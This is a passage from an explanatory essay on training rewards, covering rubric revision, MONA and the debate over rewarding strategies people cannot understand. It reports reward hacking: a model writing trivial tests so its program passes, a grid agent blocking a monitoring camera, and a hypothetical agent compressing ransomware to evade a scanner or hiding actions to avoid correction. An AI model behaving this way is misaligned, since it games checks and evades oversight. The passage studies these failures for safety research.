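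Several methods therefore revise the criteria during training. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), as described by *EvoRubrics* (2026), a strong language model compares pairs of answers at each step, identifies what makes them differ in quality, and adds this to the list of criteria if it is new. The method improved on human-written rubrics alone by up to 8 percentage points.

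Writing better criteria at the start may not be enough. *MetaRubric* (2026) revised 45.2% of the criteria for HealthBench during training. When the researchers restarted training with the final rubric fixed, they recovered only 5.0% of the original gain in one comparison and 20.7% in another. They suggest that criteria help most when they match the mistakes the model is making at the time.

If a language model proposes the new criteria, its blind spots can still affect them. When comparing the two study plans, it might notice that one sounds more encouraging and make that a criterion. Developers could instead ask it to compare plans whose results they already know. If half the students had used each plan, about 60% of those who passed would have tested themselves, compared with 20% of those who failed. A model that looked for differences between the two groups might well propose self-testing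 as a criterion, even if it would have predicted that rereading works better. The rubric could then score new plans immediately, and the developers would need slow outcome reports only to update it. They would still have to watch for plans that mention self-testing only because it raises the score.

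## Should training reward strategies that people do not understand?

Someone who reads a study plan can usually see whether it mentions self-testing only to raise its score. But if a strategy that nobody understands scores well, people may not be able to tell whether it is a brilliant idea they have missed or exploits a fault in the reward. Some researchers therefore think that the limit labellers place on training is partly a safeguard, because refusing to reward what people can't follow rules out some harmful strategies as well as some excellent ones.

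*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) compares the strategies that experts understand to the area lit by a spotlight. AlphaGo's move 37 lay outside that area. Rewarding the move was safe because the rules of Go define winning exactly, but most rewards only approximate what people want.

Faults in a reward matter even if very few strategies exploit them, because training selects whatever scores highest. Suppose that 999 out of 1,000 unfamiliar strategies work and score at most 95, while the other exploits a fault and scores 100. If training tries them all, it will select the one that exploits the fault.

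Developers usually deal with such faults by noticing the bad behaviour and changing the reward. Farquhar and colleagues describe how this could fail with an agent that learns to make money using a computer. The agent starts sending people ransomware, which is caught by a program that scans outgoing code. If the developers then penalize the agent whenever the scanner finds something, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it.

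### Rewarding the forecast instead of the result

MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") is a way of training agents so that they have no incentive to learn long plans that people don't understand. The idea is older than the name, and *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* traces it through Holden Karnofsky mainly to Paul Christiano, who also helped to develop RLHF.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training looks for the action at each step $t$ that maximizes

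$$r_t + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots\big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for the current step, the other terms are the rewards for later steps, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If a strange-looking step leads to a large reward later, training reinforces it, whether or not anyone understands the connection. MONA drops the later rewards and puts a forecast in their place, so the agent maximizes

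$$r^{I}_t + r^{A}_t$$

The immediate reward is $r^{I}_t$, and the approval $r^{A}_t$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later. The overseer is whoever supplies the reward and could be a person, a team or an AI model. The agent can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps that the overseer expects to be useful.

The overseer's approval must not depend on what happened after the step. This is prejudgement in Silver and Sutton's terms, and MONA adopts it on purpose. The overseer can still put a lot of effort into the judgement, for example by asking the agent to explain itself, setting up a prediction market or commissioning a research project.

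Farquhar and colleagues rank several ways of producing the approval by how safe they are. The safest is for the overseer to ask whether the step would help if they had to finish the task themselves. A less strict option is for the overseer to ask whether it would help if the agent carried on. Farquhar and colleagues expect this will often be the right choice, because people can judge plans they couldn't carry out. Letting the overseer watch a simulation of the agent finishing the task removes most of the protection, and using the real result turns MONA back into ordinary reinforcement learning. They therefore think forecasts will be safer for very capable agents than the hindsight feedback that made Liang and colleagues' shopping chatbot more honest.

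An agent trained with MONA may still outperform its overseer. Suppose the overseer's approval of each step equals the reward that an expert would earn by taking over after it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent then does at least as well as the expert, because it always picks the action that leaves the expert best placed. But the proof assumes that the overseer forecasts the expert's reward accurately. An overseer who wrongly expected rereading to work better would approve of it, and the mistake would go uncorrected because Friday's test results never enter the reward.

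### Ten copies of the same test

The team's most direct test of MONA used simple programming problems. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a problem, then wrote a program and was rewarded for the share of its own tests that the program passed. A fixed copy of the same model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. This imitates an overseer who can check only part of the work.

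The researchers trained on 649 problems, kept 500 for evaluation, and ran each method ten times. They told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve much.

MONA and ordinary training used exactly the same rewards. The only difference was whether the reward for the program could influence how the model wrote the tests. The reward for the tests counted a tenth as much as the reward for the program. Suppose that thorough tests lead to a program that passes 70% of them, and trivial tests lead to one that passes them all:

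| | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the tests | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Reward for the program | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Total | 0.8 | **1.1** |

Ordinary training maximizes the total, so it favours trivial tests. MONA scores the tests on the first row alone, so the model has no reason to make them trivial. Suppose the overseer noticed the problem and gave trivial tests nothing. Those tests would still earn a total of 1.0 and win under ordinary training, but MONA would then favour the thorough ones.

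The real results followed this pattern. After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a list-sorting problem, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. Leaving out the sorting made the program eight characters shorter, which raised its score by 0.016 points under a small length penalty. Later in training, the model switched to programs that always returned the same value.

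The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned less of the reward that the researchers measured during training than the model trained the ordinary way, but it did better on separate tests that neither model had written. Both models tried writing trivial tests during training, but only ordinary training reinforced this behavior.

The experiment is good evidence that MONA can stop a model from setting itself up for easy success, even when the overseer can't see that anything is wrong. But the researchers designed the task to make the fault easy to exploit, and a person who read ten identical tests would have noticed. The experiment also provides little evidence about how much performance is lost by using MONA, because simple programming problems offer few chances for a brilliant strategy that people would reject.

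### A box in front of the camera

In another of the team's experiments, an agent on a four-by-four grid is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent earns a reward for every box it pushes in, so it can block the camera with one box and then push both in.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) checked this result using data the original team released. With ordinary training, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, it never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

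MONA achieved its score with an ideal overseer, though. The original researchers calculated the overseer's approval from a policy that already did the task properly, which nobody would have for a task that people don't know how to do. Heath replaced this overseer with two simple models trained on examples to predict intended behaviour and cheating. In the best run, the agent still never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

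Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath tried most versions only once. With more training, the agent might have learned to do the task or to cheat, so the result doesn't show that a learned overseer is safe.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested a less accurate overseer by adding random errors to its forecasts and letting the agent plan several steps ahead. With larger errors, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task well, but planning further ahead also made cheating more likely. Even with large errors, some settings gave good results without any cheating. The researchers could find these settings because they knew what the cheating looked like. Developers who didn't know what fault to look for would have to guess how far ahead the agent could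 safely plan.

### What MONA leaves out

MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step. In the programming task, a model can write a program that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. In a blog post also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah say this sometimes happened, although the penalty for long programs made it a poor choice. Flattering a user also takes only one step. Labellers mostly compare single answers, so MONA wouldn't stop a model from learning to write answers that look better than they are.

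The overseer also has to divide the work into steps that are small enough to judge and that can't do unacceptable harm individually. The blog post acknowledges that this might still fail, because every step towards a harmful result might look like the best one at the time, or an agent might pursue goals its training never rewarded.

The other drawback is that the agent may not learn good strategies that people can't understand. Farquhar and colleagues say that a move like AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA. An agent could still learn a new strategy if it could explain why the strategy would work, as someone could with Karatsuba's multiplication method. But an agent that gains from convincing explanations also has a reason to mislead the overseer.

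Whether training should reward a strategy that people do not understand depends on how much harm it could do. Suppose such a strategy has a 95% chance of being worth 10 points more than the best familiar one and a 5% chance of doing harm. Allowing it gains 4.5 points on average if the harm is a loss of 100 points, but loses 40.5 on average if the harm is a loss of 1,000.

For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought developers could probably still detect and fix reward hacking (high scores earned in ways the designers didn't want) before it did catastrophic harm, and advised developers to improve their monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where even a low rate of hidden failures would be intolerable. In replies under the blog post, they said they had wanted to try more realistic tasks but struggled to get ordinary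 multi-step training to work on language models. They also said the team's core members had since moved on to other work.

### Can users correct the reward in time?

Silver and Sutton see the same limit mainly as an obstacle. They imagine training an agent on the expert opinion of 5,000 years ago, which might have attributed physical events to spirits in things. People got past such ideas by making predictions and testing them, and Silver and Sutton think an agent that can't do this will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". They also want agents to take steps that have no benefit at first, or even do harm, if those steps help later. MONA can reward such a step only if the overseer foresees the benefit.

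They accept that their approach increases some risks. People have fewer chances to intervene when an agent acts alone for a long time, and agents that move away from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret. They answer, in part, that user feedback can correct the reward.

Steven Byrnes, who researches how to align agents of this kind, replied in 2025 that this leaves the problem unsolved. The feedback only changes how the reward combines its measurements, and choosing between combinations doesn't help if a very capable agent would do something dangerous in pursuit of any of them. For example, a study assistant rewarded for exam results could steal the exam paper, and one rewarded for reported satisfaction could pressure the student into reporting it.

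Byrnes agrees that developers can correct today's agents by noticing a problem, changing the reward and training again, and expects this to keep working for some time. It would stop working once an agent could plan well enough to foresee the correction and avoid it, perhaps by hiding what it was doing.

Byrnes thinks MONA is too restrictive, however, and isn't arguing for keeping agents within what people understand. Byrnes thinks the most capable AI will probably need long-term goals, but disagrees with Silver and Sutton about whether anyone knows how to make agents with such goals safe.

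Byrnes's argument is about future agents that learn nearly all their behaviour from rewards, not language models, which Byrnes says are different because they learn most of theirs from human writing. Nobody has built the system that Silver and Sutton describe, so neither view has been tested directly. Even so, Byrnes has the stronger case on whether people would correct a faulty reward. Feedback can fix a reward only if someone notices a problem, and people are least likely to notice one when they don't understand what the agent is doing. Developers' commercial incentive to fix visible faults doesn't protect against faults they miss.

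### When a check covers everything that matters

A middle position would allow unfamiliar methods when people can check the result completely, and require understanding when they can't. Formal proof is the strongest case for allowing them. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program, started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated another hundred million through trial and error. Silver and Sutton say that it learned to prove theorems very differently from human mathematicians. This difference is not a concern, because a program checks every step and a proof has no effect until somebody uses it.

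Understanding how something works matters more when people cannot test it many times first. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* gives the example of the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers and astronomers expected it to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they had seen similar telescopes succeed.

Many goals fall between these two cases. Silver and Sutton suggest rewarding a science agent for reducing carbon dioxide, which instruments can measure accurately. But an agent could reduce it by shutting down power stations that hospitals depend on. The measurement would be correct but would leave out most of what people care about.

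Even within programming, some results can be checked more completely than others. A correct sorting program has to return the same items in the right order, and a formal proof can establish that it does so for every possible list. A program that returned its list unchanged would fail that check. Nobody could write an equally complete description of a good website, so passing tests would be much weaker evidence that a website is good.

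Checking a result doesn't reveal how the agent got it. An agent searching for a proof might break into other people's computers to get more processing power, and the proof would still be valid. Developers would need to limit what the agent can do while it works, as well as check what it produces.

A strict version of the rule would be too cautious about the study plans. Friday's test doesn't measure everything that matters to the student, but a bad week of revision does little harm, and the student can try something else next time. It seems reasonable to let an assistant learn from test results even if nobody can explain why a plan works, but to require that people understand much more about the strategies of an agent that manages a power grid.

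It can also be unclear whether anyone understands a strategy. A prediction market might correctly forecast that a step will earn a high reward even though no single trader knows why. Traders might also see that the step exploits a fault and bet on it for that reason. Farquhar and colleagues warn that the overseer would then approve the behaviour that MONA is supposed to prevent.

Requiring people to understand a strategy before training rewards it doesn't have to rule the strategy out for good. Researchers could run a trial of self-testing, find that it works, and study why. An overseer who had read the results could then approve plans that use it, without rewarding the agent for the outcomes of its own advice. This would be slower than training on Friday's test results, and somebody would first have to think self-testing was worth a trial.
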